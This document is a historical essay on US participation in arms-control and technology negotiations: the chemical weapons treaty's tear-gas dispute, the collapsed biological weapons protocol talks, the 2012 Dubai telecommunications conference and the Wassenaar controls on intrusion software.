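Tear gas and other riot-control agents briefly irritate the eyes and lungs. American forces had used them in Vietnam, and the US government held that the Geneva Protocol did not forbid this. Most countries that had stated a view disagreed. President Nixon sent the protocol to the Senate in 1970, but the Foreign Relations Committee held it up for more than four years over this question.

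The two sides then agreed that the administration could keep its legal view if it limited the military to defensive uses of tear gas. Troops could use it to control rioting prisoners of war, deal with attackers who used civilians as a screen, rescue downed aircrews and protect convoys behind the lines. President Ford put these limits into Executive Order 11850 in April 1975. Officials told the committee that changing the policy without the Senate's consent would be inconsistent with the history of the ratification, so senators had reason to treat the policy as partly theirs.

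The American draft chemical treaty of 1984 would have exempted non-lethal chemicals used for "domestic law enforcement and riot control purposes" from the whole treaty. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, told senators in May 1992 that the exemption would allow even unrestricted use of these chemicals in war. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992), shows that governments still disagreed on the question, both internally and with each other, four months before delegations agreed on a text.

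Meselson cited a declassified 1973 report on Vietnam, which had found that troops seldom used tear gas to spare civilians, the purpose its advocates had widely promoted. He also argued that soldiers allowed to use both gas and bullets would combine them instead of using gas in place of bullets. Michael Krepon, who headed the Stimson Center research institute, wanted to keep a few narrow exceptions and have governments report each use to the treaty's Executive Council.

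In the final text, delegations banned riot-control agents "as a method of warfare" but did not define the phrase, which allowed American agencies to sign without agreeing on what it covered. In June 1994 the Clinton administration told the Senate that the treaty would prohibit some wartime uses of these agents that Ford's order permitted, including their use in rescuing downed pilots. Military leaders had wanted to keep these uses, and sympathetic senators argued on their behalf.

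The Office of Technology Assessment had expected Congress to finish ratification by July 1994, but the Senate did not approve the treaty until 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. The vote was 74 to 26. One of the Senate's conditions forbade the president to change Executive Order 11850. This gave the officials who had lost the argument inside the government most of what they had wanted, and the United States joined the treaty with its own interpretation of an important ban.

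Tear gas was only one cause of the delay. Opponents also doubted that inspectors could catch a determined cheat, and a vote planned for September 1996 fell through during the presidential campaign. The administration found it easier to answer complaints about the cost to business than a complaint from its own military. Fred Webber, the president of the manufacturers' association, testified that companies had helped to write the inspection rules and had tested them repeatedly. The White House could add that the treaty would affect fewer than 2,000 companies, and that more than 90 percent of them would do little more than fill in a two-page form each year. If the United States stayed out, trade restrictions on non-members would threaten $500–600 million of chemical trade a year.

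The treaty's supporters also included the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main association of American drug companies, and the Biotechnology Industry Organization. Drug companies did not oppose arms control inspections in general.

### The talks on a biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors of its own. In 1991 the United States blocked negotiations on verification and agreed only to a study by government scientists. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention for years, and inspectors were uncovering an Iraqi biological weapons programme. US policy changed under President Clinton, and in September 1994 the parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding addition to the convention, known as the protocol. About 55 states took part from 1995, and decisions required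 consensus.

The group had enough specialists. Donald Mahley of the State Department led the American delegation, which included Alan Zelicoff, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory. The Russian delegation was the largest. Graham Pearson, who had run Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down for ten years, led a University of Bradford team that had written 33 briefing papers for the diplomats by February 2001.

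But the delegations wanted different things, according to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004), an inside account by Mahley's former deputy. Most Western governments wanted states to declare their main biological facilities and inspectors to visit some of them at random. Russian negotiators wanted legal definitions and set quantities of germs that a laboratory could hold without raising questions. Ward suspected that these would shelter an illegal programme. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to replace Western export controls with rules obliging governments to sell equipment to any buyer that promised to use it peacefully. Some developing countries also proposed in 1999 that requests for technical help should replace random visits when inspectors were short of time.

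The Russian proposal shows why the chemical schedules were hard to copy. If a laboratory could legally hold one gram of a bacterium that doubled every two hours, and the staff kept feeding it, the gram would become a kilogram in 20 hours. A plant holding a lawful amount could therefore have a weapon within a week. Ward pointed out that a few kilograms could kill thousands of people, that the equipment might fit in one room, and that a state could take over a vaccine plant when it decided to attack. The draft therefore relied mainly on the type of facility and the work done there. For example, states would declare their biological defence programmes, highest-security laboratories and large vaccine plants.

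### The drug companies' objections

In July 1998 PhRMA warned that declarations and visits could make its members lose trade secrets, reputation and money, and so raise the price of medicines, according to BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*. A drug company could hide a chemical recipe behind a shroud, but its most valuable secret might be the organism itself, and an inspector who took a sample would have the whole product. Congress accepted this concern in a law of November 1999, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons Convention* (2016). Lawmakers recognized that losing one bacterial strain could cost billions of dollars, and they proposed trial visits at companies during and after the negotiations.

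In September 2000 PhRMA declined to send a witness to a congressional hearing on the protocol. The chairman, Christopher Shays, regretted its "timidity", though he noted that it had made its views known to the administration. The hearing record, the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001), contains evidence that could have reassured the companies. Susan Koch of the Defense Department testified that its facilities had hosted 270 inspections and other monitoring activities under the chemical treaty since 1997, with no known leak of sensitive information. But most of these took place at weapons depots and destruction plants, so they provide little evidence about visits to a drug factory.

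Some specialists from the companies thought the problem could be solved. The Stimson Center's *The Pivotal Importance of a Technically Sound BWC Monitoring Protocol* reported that 35 experts from industry, universities and defence firms, in a series of discussions, urged the government and companies to test monitoring methods fully before anyone concluded a protocol. By November 2004, three years after the protocol talks ended, industry scientists were drawing up detailed plans for trial inspections with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. CSIS reported that earlier industry groups had disputed that monitoring must expose trade secrets.

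### The American mock inspections

The American government had run its own trial inspections from 1994 to 1996 at vaccine plants, university laboratories and biological defence sites. Zelicoff's *An Impractical Protocol* described teams of microbiologists, weapons experts and interpreters who did not know the sites beforehand. They tested several kinds of inspection, from general confidence-building visits to investigations of an alleged attack.

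Only the investigations of alleged attacks produced reliable results. The general visits left inspectors less confident that a legal site was complying with the convention. Vaccine plants carried out almost all the steps of weapons production except filling bombs. Even small laboratories rarely kept a central record of their organisms, so their declarations contained mistakes that looked like concealment.

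Suppose, for example, that two of 1,000 declared sites are illegal, and that a visit raises suspicion at 90 percent of illegal sites and 10 percent of legal ones. If inspectors visited every site, they would on average suspect about 102, of which about 100 would be legal. Fewer than 2 percent of the suspicions would be correct, yet each could damage a company's reputation.

Pearson and his colleagues, who supported the protocol, reasonably replied that its purpose was to make countries' activities more visible over time, and that visits were one part of a system that included declarations and investigations. Under the chemical treaty, governments had learned a lot from reading each other's declarations. *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024), a history of the Bradford project by two people who worked on it, repeats this argument and adds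 that American officials had judged the protocol by a national standard that was not in its negotiating mandate.

The American and British trials cannot be compared directly. The British trials had mainly tested whether hosts could protect their secrets, while the American ones tested whether inspectors could tell a legal site from an illegal one, which is much harder. Inspections of a chemical plant might also have done badly on the American test.

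Britain shared its findings while the other delegations were still arguing about the rules. In Washington, Zelicoff wrote, most agencies wanted to share the mock-inspection study, but one member of the National Security Council staff blocked its release until late in the talks. By the time Western governments received the results, which were the main evidence against a system of visits, their negotiators had spent years defending that system.

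### A delegation without a settled position

According to Ward, American agencies disagreed from 1995 to 2000 over how closely a biological weapons agreement should follow the chemical treaty. One faction wanted to adapt that treaty, with wide declarations and random visits. The other considered biology too different and wanted few declarations, a small organization and strong investigations of suspected violations. American policy began close to the second position and slowly moved toward a mixture of the two. In July 1998 the United States joined 28 other states in a paper that called for declarations, visits and rapid investigations. European governments kept pressing for a fuller version of the chemical model, hoping their allies inside the American government would win the argument.

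Mahley gave a similar account in 2010, recalling that cabinet officials had never made the protocol a priority or discussed it regularly. Agencies did enough work to show what was wrong with other countries' proposals, but nobody made them develop alternatives. The Federation of American Scientists, which supported the protocol, complained in 2001 that the Clinton administration had left the American role to mid-level officials "with their own agendas". Zelicoff, who opposed the protocol, also blamed weak leadership.

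In 1987, President Reagan settled an equally bad dispute among the ozone agencies within weeks, but the disagreement in the biological talks lasted for most of Clinton's presidency without a comparable decision.

### The rejection of July 2001

On 30 March 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a 210-page compromise, according to Rissanen's *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*. Few delegations got all they wanted. American critics disliked the visits and a rule that let a simple majority of the 51-member Executive Council (26 votes) block an investigation on another state's territory. The chemical treaty required three quarters of its council to block one.

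President Bush had been in office for two months. According to Democracy Now!'s *Confidential Bush Administration Review Urges Scrapping*, Mahley himself had proposed a review of the policy, and he led the officials from the State, Defense and Commerce departments, among others, who carried it out. They found 38 problems with the text and advised the White House to reject it, *The New York Times* reported that May in an article cited by the Arms Control Association's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*.

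When the group met again in July, speakers for more than 50 states said Tóth's text should be the basis for a final decision. On 25 July Mahley told the other delegations that the text would neither improve verification nor deter cheats, and would put national security and business secrets at risk. He said the United States would not accept it "even with changes", according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. Japan's head of delegation concluded that the work would have to start over, CBS News reported.

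### Four explanations for the two outcomes

The Federation of American Scientists partly blamed the Clinton administration, which it said had made little effort to recruit biotechnology leaders the way an earlier administration had recruited chemical executives. Support from drug companies would have weakened one of Mahley's objections. But the chemical companies had begun supporting a ban in 1978 for their own reasons, without officials having to persuade them. Drug companies had no damage to their reputations like that from Agent Orange to repair. Shays praised them as leaders in the fight against disease at the same hearing where he complained of their absence. Better treatment might have persuaded some drug companies to take part, but they had much less to gain from it than the chemical companies did.

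The change of president explains the timing and finality of the decision. Zelicoff had expected the new administration to ask for a smaller protocol limited to investigations, with more talks later, but it gave up the whole approach. The objections were much older, though. USINFO (2001), a US government news service, reported that Mahley told the delegations this was "not a new perspective". In July 2000, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had warned allies that the United States would not accept a protocol that weakened efforts against biological weapons.

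It is less clear whether the talks would have succeeded without the American rejection. Pearson (2004), in *Two Decades of Strengthening CBW Prohibitions*, believed that agreement was close. Ward thought the talks were doomed, and he had documents to support this view. In May 2001 China, Iran, Pakistan and others had called for a return to the old draft, with its hundreds of disputed passages, and Russia still wanted its definitions. Under the consensus rule any of them could have blocked the protocol, but none had to do so in public because the United States rejected it first. Pearson and Ward had spent years on opposite sides of the question, and each preferred the answer that blamed someone else.

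The technical difficulty was greater than in the chemical talks, which probably explains why American agencies found it easy to criticize every proposal and why the companies saw more risk than benefit. But British, German and Swedish officials knew the same biology and still wanted the protocol. They disagreed with the Americans mainly about how much certainty a treaty should provide. According to Zelicoff, the American test was whether inspectors would more likely than not detect a violation before a state could use its weapons, and no other government had discussed this standard in detail.

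At the convention's 2022 review conference, the American delegation said governments should again explore "possible verification measures". Advances in biotechnology since 2001 had, if anything, made a secret programme easier to hide.

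## The mixed American delegation at the 2012 telecommunications conference

Eleven years after the biological weapons talks collapsed, the United States went to Dubai to negotiate revisions to a telecommunications treaty. It had clear limits on what it would accept and the unanimous backing of Congress, and its accredited delegation included dozens of company employees. Most of the proposals it feared were dropped from the text, but it still refused to sign the final version, which 89 other countries signed.

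### The 1988 regulations and two models of control

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and telephone standards. One of its treaties, the International Telecommunication Regulations, contains general principles for connecting national networks. Governments negotiated it in Melbourne in 1988 and did not renegotiate it until the 2012 conference in Dubai, according to ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications (Dubai, 2012)*.

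The 1988 text did not mention the internet, and several groups of governments wanted the new one to cover it. Robert McDowell, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, later listed their proposals for Congress in *Fighting for Internet Freedom* (McDowell, 2013). He strongly opposed all of them, but he cited the conference document behind each one. Russia and a group of Arab states wanted governments to have a say over internet names and addresses, which direct traffic to the right computer. Others wanted power over the routes traffic took.

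Some African and Arab governments also wanted foreign internet companies to pay the networks that delivered their content. In the old telephone system, the caller's company paid the foreign company that completed the call. On the same principle, an American video company would pay a phone company in Senegal for delivering a film to a viewer there. Poorer countries would gain revenue for their networks, but American officials expected the charges to reduce traffic. They also feared that governments would use rules on routing or security as an excuse for censorship.

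These disputes reflected two models of who should run the internet. In the intergovernmental model, states decide, usually with one vote each. In the multistakeholder model, companies, engineers and civil society join governments in seeking consensus. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit body, coordinates domain names this way, and volunteer engineers write the technical standards. NTIA's *The Necessity of an Inclusive, Transparent and Participatory Internet* (2012), a joint statement by three American officials just before the conference, argued that no single party controlled the internet.

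Foreign governments had some reason to doubt that. The US Commerce Department still supervised ICANN's management of the root, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .ir. Half of *Comments of the Internet Governance Project* (Mueller, Mathiason and colleagues, 2005), a submission to a UN summit, was about this American role.

That summit, the World Summit on the Information Society, met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. David Gross of the State Department led the American effort to prevent UN control of the internet. The Geneva text called policy authority over internet issues the "sovereign right of States". In Tunis, governments kept that sentence but added that existing arrangements had worked effectively, with the private sector leading day-to-day operations. They also created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting with no decision-making power. Both sides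 could therefore quote the Tunis text in their favour, and they did so in Dubai.

### A delegation of about a hundred

The head of the delegation, Terry Kramer, was a former executive at the mobile phone company Vodafone and had never attended an ITU treaty conference, but experienced officials worked under him. The State Department, the FCC and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, shared most of the responsibility. Defense, Justice and Homeland Security also sent people.

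Only registered users can see the ITU's *Final list of participants* (2013), so the figures here for the delegation's size come from its members. During the first week, i2Coalition's *WCIT-12 Update* (2012), a report for internet infrastructure companies, put the number at 110. On 13 December Kramer told reporters that he had 100 people, about 50 from government, 40 from industry and 10 from civil society, according to a transcript in *US Ambassador Kramer's Remarks on the WCIT*, which Tamanikaiwaimaro (2012) sent to a mailing list of internet users.

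American companies had long been able to advise the State Department on ITU business through a standing committee. NTIA explained that the department could accept or reject the committee's advice. Some companies had also sent employees on delegations. RCR Wireless reported that, during George W. Bush's presidency, companies were alarmed to find that a campaign donation could keep an expert off a delegation. Scott Harris, a former head of the FCC's international bureau, told the trade paper that these experts were good at persuading other countries.

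Kramer used his outside members to explain technical matters, such as why a government might want rules on spam, and to talk to other delegations. A reporter asked about lobbying by Google and by Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols. Kramer replied that members from industry had to sign an agreement to represent the national interest, though he admitted that some of their ideas reflected "their own self-interest". The agreement could hardly remove a conflict of interest, but the conflict seldom showed because many of the companies wanted what the government wanted.

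The delegation's members had very different backgrounds. Bill Smith worked for the payment company PayPal. Eli Dourado had co-founded WCITLeaks, a website that published leaked ITU documents because its founders thought the process was too secretive, according to Technology Liberation Front (2013). Harold Feld came from Public Knowledge, a consumer group that often opposes phone companies. He could not discuss the substance of the conference in public because the delegation had only one spokesperson.

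In the same post, Public Knowledge (2012) explained why a large delegation was useful. The full meeting sent disputed articles to a committee, which passed them to working groups, and these could set up smaller groups and informal discussions. Several might meet at once, and a delegation of three could not follow them all.

Other countries brought outsiders too. ICANN's *At-Large Community Members Participating in the WCIT in Dubai* lists one user representative, Olivier Crépin-Leblond, on the British delegation and another, the academic Wolfgang Kleinwächter, on the German one. Lazanski also wrote *The obscure threat to the internet you need to know about* as a member of the British delegation. Gross, who had left government and attended as a private member of the American team, was pleased that many developing countries had included companies and civil society (*Testimony of Amb. David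 A. Gross*). He gave some of the credit to the ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré. But Kramer said people from industry and civil society in other countries kept asking him to pass messages to their own governments.

### The resolution from Congress

Before the conference, both houses of Congress unanimously passed a resolution telling the delegation to oppose international control of the internet. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Fighting for Internet Freedom* (2013) shows that the resolution expressed only the opinion of Congress, and that its sponsors were drafting a binding law two months after the Dubai conference. In practice, the resolution still left Kramer little freedom, because any treaty he signed would have to pass the Senate, where nobody had objected to it.

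Several foreign officials told Gross at the end of the conference that they had known the United States would not sign a text with internet provisions. This is the bargaining advantage that Putnam described. But once other governments believed that any mention of the internet would lose the American signature, they had little reason to give up their last few sentences to get it.

According to Next TV's *Ambassador Kramer*, Washington could also accept a conference without agreement, as long as the 1988 wording stayed in force. The supporters of change had no such fallback, since the old text contained nothing they wanted.

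### The argument over two words

The first dispute was over which organisations the treaty covered. The 1988 regulations applied to "recognized operating agencies", meaning public telephone companies such as AT&T and Verizon. Some governments wanted to delete "recognized". Kramer told reporters that the broader term would also cover internet companies, private and government networks, and amateur radio operators (Kramer (2012), in *Development and Progress of the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT)*).

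The United States and Canada asked the conference to settle this before anything else. Delegates agreed fairly quickly on the definition of telecommunications but not on the agencies. The Americans had held 25 bilateral meetings by the end of the first week, but they declined to negotiate on subjects they thought were outside the treaty, such as cybersecurity. Their refusal denied these subjects legitimacy, though it presumably also left more of the drafting to governments that wanted them in the text.

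In the second week, delegates compromised on most of the disputed articles. The table compares the proposals McDowell listed with the wording in ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed* and related ITU records.

| Subject | Proposals the Americans opposed | What the conference adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All operating agencies | "Authorized operating agencies" that serve the public |
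| Routing | Government control of routes | Companies choose routes by mutual agreement |
| Payment | Charges on content companies | No such charges; a resolution asks for further study of payments between carriers |
| Spam | International rules on spam | States "should endeavour" to limit unsolicited bulk messages |
| Security | International rules on cybersecurity | States "shall" try to keep networks secure and robust |
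| Names and addresses | A role for governments or the ITU | Nothing on internet names and addresses |
| Internet governance | A chapter in the treaty | A separate, non-binding resolution |

A new sentence in the first article also excluded the content of communications from the regulations. The Americans had wanted such a limit, but they still objected to the article on bulk messages. They argued that spam is a kind of content and that a government cannot filter it without looking at what people send. McDowell also complained that the ITU's constitution did not define "authorized operating agencies", though the new regulations described them as agencies that a state authorizes or recognizes to serve the public. The American worry had some basis, because a government that licenses its internet providers could argue that they qualify. However, such a government could already regulate those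 providers at home.

### The last two nights

Touré had promised that the conference would avoid internet governance and hold no votes. Russia soon submitted a proposal that defined a "national Internet segment". At the end of the first week, the United Arab Emirates announced a combined text with China, Saudi Arabia and several others that contained nearly all the Russian ideas. Touré then suggested addressing the internet in a non-binding resolution instead of the treaty.

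Kleinwächter's *WCIT and Internet Governance* (CircleID, 2012) describes what happened next. The resolution referred to the Tunis paragraph on the sovereign right of states but left out the one praising existing arrangements. This would have been easy to repair, but when a delegation proposed adding the missing paragraph, well after midnight on the second Wednesday, Saudi Arabia objected and Russia threatened to bring back the combined text if anyone changed the resolution. At nearly two in the morning the chairman asked to "measure the room's temperature". Between 50 and 60 delegations raised their hands in favour and between 30 and 40 against, while others were asleep. The chairman declared the resolution adopted, then explained the next day that this had not been a vote.

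The following evening a group of African states asked for a sentence recognising member states' right to international telecommunication services. They were objecting to American sanctions, which had cut off people in countries such as Sudan from Google services, software and domain registrars. Western delegates answered that human rights belong to individuals, and that giving governments such a right would help repressive ones escape sanctions. Iran called for a formal vote, and the sentence passed by 77 to 33 with 8 abstentions, according to the Internet Governance Project, an academic research group. The engineers in the American delegation could do nothing about this grievance, because it came from American foreign policy.

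Immediately afterwards Kramer announced that the United States would not sign. He gave five reasons: the definition of agencies, spam, network security, proposals on internet governance and the internet resolution. The right of access was not among them, and he told reporters that voting had not been "the big issue". Larry Strickling, the head of NTIA, gave more weight to the ITU's broken promises on consensus and the internet. Smith, the PayPal employee, also stressed consensus in CircleID's *WCIT Denouement* (2012).

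The vote may have decided the matter for the European allies. McDowell thought that many of them were willing to accept the text until Iran intervened. Crépin-Leblond, who was in the room with the British, wrote that the European Union countries had come very close to signing despite serious reservations. The American delegation's arguments had evidently not been enough to persuade its own allies, who left only after the other side pushed too far.

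### Who signed

In Dubai, 89 of the 144 states present and entitled to sign did so, according to ITU's *The treaty signing process explained*. In 1988, 112 states had signed on the spot. Some of the 55 that did not sign in Dubai wanted to consult their capitals before deciding and could join later.

The ITU's published list of signatories includes 38 African states, 26 from Asia and the Pacific, 18 from the Americas, six from eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, and only Turkey from the ITU's western European region. Together they had about 3.8 billion people, more than half of the world's population. The countries that did not sign included the United States, nearly all of Europe, Japan, India and Kenya. Milton Mueller, who ran the Internet Governance Project, estimated that the non-signatories had about two thirds of the telecommunications and internet economy.

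The delegation did well, judged by its own limits. The treaty does not mention the internet, and the 1988 rules still govern relations between a country that joined the new treaty and one that did not. Domestic support also held. USCIB's *Business Disappointed by WCIT Outcome, but Supports U.S. Stance* gave the view of large American companies, and Public Knowledge's *Internet Freedom Hearing Includes Rare Moment of Congressional Consensus* came from a group that disagrees with many of those companies on domestic regulation. Any quarrels among the agencies are still not public, since nobody has released memoranda like those from the ozone dispute.

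The delegation did much worse at persuading other countries. Kramer named eleven that had voiced concerns straight after his announcement, and of those only Egypt went on to sign. But Mexico and South Korea, close American partners, also signed, as did Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa. Kramer suggested many of the countries that disagreed were newer to the internet. That cannot explain why South Korea and Singapore signed, because both were among the most connected countries in the world.

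Bitange Ndemo, who led Kenya's delegation and sided with the Americans, said that many signatories had been coerced, according to Next TV's *House United Against Government Internet Incursions*. Other delegates offered a simpler explanation. The multistakeholder bodies are open to anyone, but many governments cannot afford to send specialists to their meetings. The United States had brought forty people from industry to praise this system, and some of the governments they addressed could not afford to take part in it. Crépin-Leblond wrote that developing countries could take part in only two places, the Internet Governance Forum, "where nobody listens to them", and the ITU, where they have a voice. In *International Treaty Puts Free Internet in Jeopardy* (2013), even McDowell called their exclusion for economic and logistical reasons "unacceptable".

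### Whether the experts hardened the position

In the Internet Governance Project's *ITU-phobia* (2012), Mueller wrote that the delegation had won without realizing it, because it had kept out virtually everything it opposed. He blamed its refusal to sign on a fear of the ITU that was strongest among internet industry figures such as Cerf. The ITU had no power to enforce anything and no control over internet standards or addresses. Mueller argued that if Washington really believed a revision could threaten the internet, it should have blocked the process years earlier, but in 2008 it had declared a revision important and necessary.

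Crépin-Leblond's reply to Mueller shows how technical knowledge can make harmless-looking words seem dangerous. He read the security article alongside a new ITU standard for deep packet inspection, a technique for examining the contents of internet traffic, and feared that the two would push countries to install inspection equipment. Mueller answered that the article did not mention the standard, the internet or inspection. The deputy head of the American delegation was not alarmed either, and had told reporters that the standard was a tool for managing traffic and that the ITU's standards assembly had adopted it without opposition.

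But vague language can acquire a meaning later. A commenter on Mueller's analysis recalled that Britain's telephone regulator in the 1980s had a duty to protect the "quality" of services and used that duty to control the content of premium-rate calls. Mueller replied that this was a reason to worry about national governments, which do not need an ITU treaty to censor their own citizens. He was right about the law, but Crépin-Leblond worried that a treaty would make such censorship respectable. Network specialists have no special authority on that question.

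The diagnosis of ITU-phobia does not fit Kramer well. Ermert (2012) reported in *US Ambassador On WCIT* that when a former White House official called for abolishing the ITU before the conference, Kramer answered that the ITU was not the problem. After refusing to sign, he said that he saw few near-term risks in the new text. He even said the regulations were not legally binding, although ITU's *New global telecoms treaty agreed in Dubai* (2012) described them as a binding treaty. Since he thought the dangers were small and refused anyway, he was probably responding to something besides the engineers' fears, most likely his instructions from home and how little there was to lose by leaving.

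The make-up of other delegations does not settle the question. Crépin-Leblond noted that most countries with mixed delegations had not signed, but those countries were mostly rich democracies with large internet companies, and they would probably have resisted an ITU role whoever they sent. Before the conference began, the European Parliament had urged EU governments to reject changes that would harm the internet, according to CFR, an American foreign policy institute.

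The outside experts may have influenced the position earlier, when companies and internet engineers were explaining to Congress and the agencies what the proposals would do. Smith wrote that the delegation's positions drew on input from some 100 delegates, but without dated drafts nobody can tell which positions changed because of that advice. The chemical companies of the 1980s had wanted a treaty and worked to make it tolerable, whereas the internet companies were content with the existing rules. Because the delegation was full of such companies, many of its members could explain what was wrong with a draft, but few had any reason to try to save it.

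### After Dubai

The new regulations took effect on 1 January 2015. In the meantime, the ITU held a policy forum on internet governance in May 2013. The expert group that prepared it again mixed government officials with company staff. According to the ITU's list, its American members came from AT&T and Google as well as the State Department and NTIA, and its British members included an adviser from British Telecom.

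In 2016 the Commerce Department let its contract with ICANN expire, ending its supervision of the root, a privilege that had weakened the American case. Mueller, who had raised the issue in 2005, wrote a book on the change and discussed it in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us* (Hendrix, 2025). In December 2025 the UN General Assembly completed its twenty-year review of the Geneva and Tunis summits and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. Gross had warned in 2013 that the forum might run out of money.

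Government and industry experts still develop American positions together before each world radio conference, according to Koh's testimony to a Senate committee (*Written Testimony of Grace Koh*, 2026). These conferences deal with radio frequencies, an area where almost every government accepts the ITU's authority.

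## Export controls on intrusion software, written in 2013 and rewritten in 2017

In December 2013, a year after the Dubai conference, 41 governments agreed in Vienna to restrict exports of tools for breaking into computers. Security researchers soon objected that the wording would also restrict the work of defending computers. In June 2016 two of them joined the American delegation, and in December 2017 the governments amended the text. This is about as close as diplomacy comes to a before-and-after test of technical advice, because nearly all the same governments negotiated the same text in the same forum. But the two researchers were also on the delegation in December 2016, when the other governments refused most of the changes the Americans wanted.

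### A voluntary list

The states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, coordinate their export controls on weapons and on "dual-use" goods, civilian products with military uses. They keep a common list and promise to require an export licence for everything on it. The list covers what companies and individuals send abroad, whereas the UN talks on cyber norms concern what governments do.

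The Wassenaar Arrangement is not a treaty, and its control list has legal force only through each member's own law. New America's *A Guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* noted that South Africa's rules still referred to the 2010 list after the 2013 changes. Members submit proposals in March, debate them during the year and decide in December. Every member has to agree to a change, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. China has never joined.

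### The wording of 2013

After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, European governments discovered that European firms had sold him systems for secretly monitoring the internet, according to WTTL (2013), a trade newsletter. France and Britain then proposed two new controls, one on internet surveillance equipment and one on hacking tools. Britain called its target "offensive cyber tools", according to *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology* (Omanovic, 2013), written for the campaign group Privacy International. Wolf (2016), the assistant commerce secretary responsible for American export rules, named three companies whose products the hacking control was meant to cover: Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma in Germany and Vupen in France.

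The text defined "intrusion software" as software built or altered to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to bypass a device's protections. The software also had to extract or change data, or make the device run instructions from outside.

The drafters put controls on the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and on the "technology", or technical know-how, for developing it. They left the software itself off the list because otherwise anyone who forwarded an infected email to another country could have become an illegal exporter.

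The control on know-how caused most of the trouble. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program has to show the manufacturer how an attacker could use it, often with a short piece of working code, because the engineers need this to judge the danger and write a fix. That explanation is also know-how for developing intrusion software. So are the analyses of an attacker's code, and of the tools that control it, that investigators in several countries exchange after an attack. The wording applied regardless of who received the information or why.

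Iain Mulholland, the senior security engineer at the software company VMware, gave Congress an example of the licences needed to report and fix one flaw. A researcher in Poland, working for a Dutch company, reported the flaw to VMware, which had its response team in the United States and Canada and its repair team in India. Mulholland counted licences from Poland to the Netherlands, from each of those countries to the United States, and from the United States to Canada, plus several for foreign employees in American offices. The Canadian licence was unnecessary because the American draft rule exempted Canada, but he left out India, which was not exempt.

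Information that was already published needed no licence. A researcher could therefore avoid applying for one by posting details of a flaw online, where attackers would learn of it as soon as the manufacturer did.

### Who agreed to it

The House Oversight Committee's *Wassenaar* (2016), a transcript of the hearing at which Mulholland testified, is the best record of how the American government came to accept the text. Ann Ganzer of the State Department headed the delegation, but a team from several agencies handled the detailed negotiation without her in the room. Her superior, Vann Van Diepen, approved the cable that set out which proposals the team could accept. State, Commerce and Defense all had to agree.

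The Commerce Department had also shown the original idea to its technical advisory committees, made up of industry volunteers, and they had not objected. Wolf said the committees had some cybersecurity expertise at the time and "more now". But Cheri McGuire of Symantec, a large security company, said that as far as the company knew, no security firm had been represented on them. She said the committees had also seen different wording from the text that governments adopted.

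Some technical advice went into the 2013 text, but the people who would have spotted the problem probably never saw the final version. Companies could not check it either. The day after the vote, a senior Microsoft official emailed the White House with questions and was told to read the text, which the arrangement had not yet released.

Ganzer told the hearing that she would have negotiated differently in 2013 if she had known what she knew in 2016, but would have made the same decisions with the information she had at the time.

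### The American draft rule

Commerce Department officials began to see the problem themselves while turning the text into regulations. They normally publish Wassenaar changes as final rules, but on 20 May 2015 they published this one as a draft and asked for comments. The draft would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, according to *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

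More than 260 comments arrived within 60 days, nearly all of them negative. Wolf said the first questions from companies showed that security specialists understood the terms differently from the export control agencies. Symantec expected to need at least 1,000 new licences, compared with fewer than a dozen before. Microsoft received more than 1,000 reports of flaws a year and thought each might need three to five licences, or 3,000 to 5,000 in all.

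Companies had an interest in making the burden sound as heavy as possible. But civil society groups, which broadly shared the aim of keeping spyware from repressive governments, also warned that the draft could make it almost impossible to report some flaws. The Department of Homeland Security was also concerned because its emergency response team relied on foreign counterparts every day (Schneck, 2016).

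In December 2015 more than 100 members of Congress from both parties wrote to Susan Rice, the national security adviser, and the hearing followed in January. At the hearing, Van Diepen (2016) conceded that the draft had "missed the mark". He still hoped a better American rule would be enough, since 31 Wassenaar members had already adopted the control and most had applied it for over a year without apparent controversy. Mulholland replied that those countries had small security industries, so the control had little to disrupt. McGuire said countries were interpreting the text so differently that Symantec was holding back a product in one of them while its lawyers worked out what to do.

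There was also little sign that the control was working. Cristin Goodwin of Microsoft pointed out that Italy had licensed Hacking Team to keep selling its software, and that the company's leaked emails showed sales to Ethiopia and Sudan.

On 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told a dozen trade associations that the United States would return to Vienna to propose removing the control on know-how and to discuss the controls on products (WTTL 2016).

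### Two researchers in Vienna

Mulholland and Katie Moussouris, who had created Microsoft's first programme to reward people for reporting flaws, joined the technical meetings in June 2016. In The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, Moussouris wrote that they had not represented any government department. But according to Pindrop, a phone security company, she also told a conference that "we take our marching orders from the National Security Adviser". Like the company employees in Dubai, they could only advise on the delegation's position.

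Moussouris told the other delegations what the 2013 text covered by mistake and what it missed. The discussions were often about language, and she recalled hours of argument over a hyphen. By September the group had reworked the wording on know-how. Then, she said, "countries started getting cold feet" because nobody knew what the next American administration would want after the November election.

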